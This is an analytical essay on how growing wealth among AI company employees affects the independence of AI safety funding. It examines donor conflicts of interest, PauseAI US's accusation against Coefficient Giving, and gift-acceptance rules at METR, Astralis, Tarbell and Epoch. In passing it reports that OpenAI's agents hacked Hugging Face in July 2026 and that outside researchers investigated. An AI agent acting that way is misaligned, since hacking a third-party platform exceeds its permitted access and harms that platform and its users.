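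An evaluation group can depend on Anthropic's share price even if it owns no shares. Suppose the group gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic's staff, then finds a fault that would delay a new model and lower the share price by 20%. A donor with $9 million in shares would lose $1.8 million. The donor might be glad that the group found the fault and give again, but the group's director can't be sure of that when deciding how strongly to word the report.

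The same problem could affect the whole field if AI shares fell. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that as AI wealth replaces older money, a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when those checks were most needed. Its example is Redwood Research, which received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers investigating the hack.

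A fall in AI shares would shrink donors' budgets unless they had already sold. The need for checks on AI would depend on why the shares fell, since a serious accident would make checks more urgent, while disappointing progress might make them less so. Most of Coefficient's money currently comes from a fortune made at Facebook, though a crash in AI shares would probably reduce that too.

### Work that donors may pass over

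Donors can leave a type of work unfunded without planning to. Suppose 1,000 Anthropic employees each consider donating to a group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Some think a halt is impossible, some think it would help less careful companies, and others feel awkward about campaigning against their colleagues. The group gets nothing because each employee has a sincere reason to give elsewhere.

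According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to get much of the new money. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning. He could be right about what works, but if most donors agree with him, groups that want to slow companies down will have to find other funders.

The effect would be weaker if donors made their own decisions. If Anthropic's staff gave $500 million to AI safety in a year and 1% of it went to groups that want a pause, those groups would get $5 million, enough to employ about 33 people at $150,000 each. A few dissenting engineers could therefore make a large difference, but they are less likely to if they leave the choice to an adviser who doesn't recommend such groups.

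### The accusation by PauseAI US

PauseAI US campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer.

Coefficient has links to Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he and Tuna later moved the stake to a nonprofit, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The article put the stake's value at about $500 million in November 2025. If that estimate used the September 2025 share price and the nonprofit has kept the shares, they were worth almost $3 billion at the listing price.

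The move weakens the accusation, but the couple intend to put any large return into philanthropy, so how much they can give away still depends partly on Anthropic's success. They own no stake in OpenAI.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient lacked the personal stakes others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Coefficient supports Redwood, so it does fund people who investigate AI companies, though the investigation in July concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which still published Elmore's accusation.

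The lack of a grant from Coefficient is weak evidence of its motives, because Coefficient also rejects many proposals that don't threaten Anthropic. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* noted that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell below Coefficient's funding bar. Funders can also avoid protest groups for other reasons. For instance, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

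A financial interest in AI doesn't determine what a donor will support. Jaan Tallinn's fortune may depend heavily on AI, but he still wants to restrict it. His funding priorities include speed limits, off-switches and committees that could veto new systems.

The public evidence doesn't show that Coefficient rejected PauseAI US to protect Anthropic. A more plausible explanation is that its staff share many of Anthropic's views about which policies are realistic, but nobody has shown that either. Outsiders would need to compare how Coefficient treats similar proposals for and against strict limits on AI companies, but its public database lists only the grants it made. Even if shared views are the reason, PauseAI US still lacks the money, and a donor who disagrees with those views has an opportunity to fund it.

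### Donors who know the field

Many of these donors joined Anthropic because they were already worried about AI. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than anyone. An engineer who has trained large models can probably spot a weak research plan faster than a generalist at a foundation.

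This expertise helps most with technical research. It helps less with deciding whether Anthropic should submit to outside control, because the donor's salary, shares and friendships all bias them towards one answer. Wenar wants the whole industry held accountable because he expects companies to find competitive pressure hard to resist. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, warns Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who thought success in business had made them wise philanthropists.

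### What groups accept and refuse

Organisations have responded to these conflicts with very different rules.

| Organisation | Rule | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions | Officials paying for an assessment of their own decisions | It turns down gifts it could use |
| Astralis | No money from major AI companies or their employees | Industry donors influencing which groups it funds | It can't use the largest new source of money |
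| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | No money from frontier AI companies and, at present, none from their employees | Journalists depending on people they write about | It must raise more from other donors |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies | No conflict, but it avoids losing income | Readers may doubt its figures |
| Coefficient Giving | By default, gives away equity from its AI and biosecurity investments | Its policy staff favouring companies it partly owns | AI safety loses any profit |

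METR's rule, as worded, would let it accept money from an ordinary engineer at a company it assesses, though METR told Transformer that its practice is generally much stricter. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have published no policy on gifts from AI companies' employees, so outsiders can't tell what they would refuse.

Former employees are a harder case because an engineer who leaves Anthropic may keep her shares for years. Neither METR's rule nor Astralis's clearly covers her, going by the published descriptions. Pooled funds can also hide where money comes from. If she gives to a fund that supports METR, METR would have to ask the fund about its donors. Astralis avoids part of this problem by refusing such gifts itself, so its grantees don't have to check every donor.

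Epoch AI's policy may suit its work better than it would suit METR's. Epoch publishes data that other researchers can check, while an evaluator like METR often has access to confidential material that they can't see. Epoch's $68 million from Coefficient also makes it easier for Epoch to turn down an AI company that wants favourable treatment, though the money makes Epoch more dependent on Coefficient.

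Coefficient's rule deals with a conflict of interest on the funder's side, because Coefficient funds groups that help shape the laws for companies it invests in. The Against Malaria Foundation explains in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive the equity immediately, so that Coefficient's policy work stays "credibly independent". If a $20 million investment grew to $200 million, all of it would go to the charity and none to AI safety.

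Coefficient might still benefit indirectly. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and if it later cut those grants because the shares had done well, it would have more money for other causes. Manifund reports that the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The rule works best if Coefficient ignores the equity when deciding its grants to the charity. The rule covers only future equity, so the Anthropic stake from 2021 presumably falls outside it. It also doesn't stop Coefficient from advising donors who own Anthropic shares.

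### Which grants become more valuable

As industry-linked money grows, independent donors will find better opportunities among groups that can't take it or are unlikely to be offered it. Suppose the next dollar does 5 units of good at an alignment lab and 5 at an evaluator that refuses industry money. If new donors double the lab's funding and returns are logarithmic, another dollar to the lab does 2.5 units of good. A dollar to the evaluator still does 5, so an independent donor now does twice as much good by giving to the evaluator.

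METR and Tarbell, for example, were both on Scott Alexander's list of groups that could use more money well, and both refuse at least some industry money. Policy groups that need recognisably conservative or European donors are in a similar position, because a gift from a San Francisco engineer may not give them the independence they need. Groups that want strict limits on AI companies could also gain, and so could groups that lobby for such limits, since Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying.

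Some shareholders in AI companies will reject a campaign because it threatens their wealth, and others because it is badly run. An independent donor has to work out which, because their refusal alone doesn't make a group effective. Her advantage also shrinks if Coefficient responds to the new money by moving its own grants towards the same gaps.

That response would be good for the field, and AI companies' employees can encourage it. An Anthropic engineer who admires METR but can't give to it could fund alignment research that Coefficient would otherwise have paid for. Coefficient could then spend the savings on groups that won't take her money, though it might spend them elsewhere.
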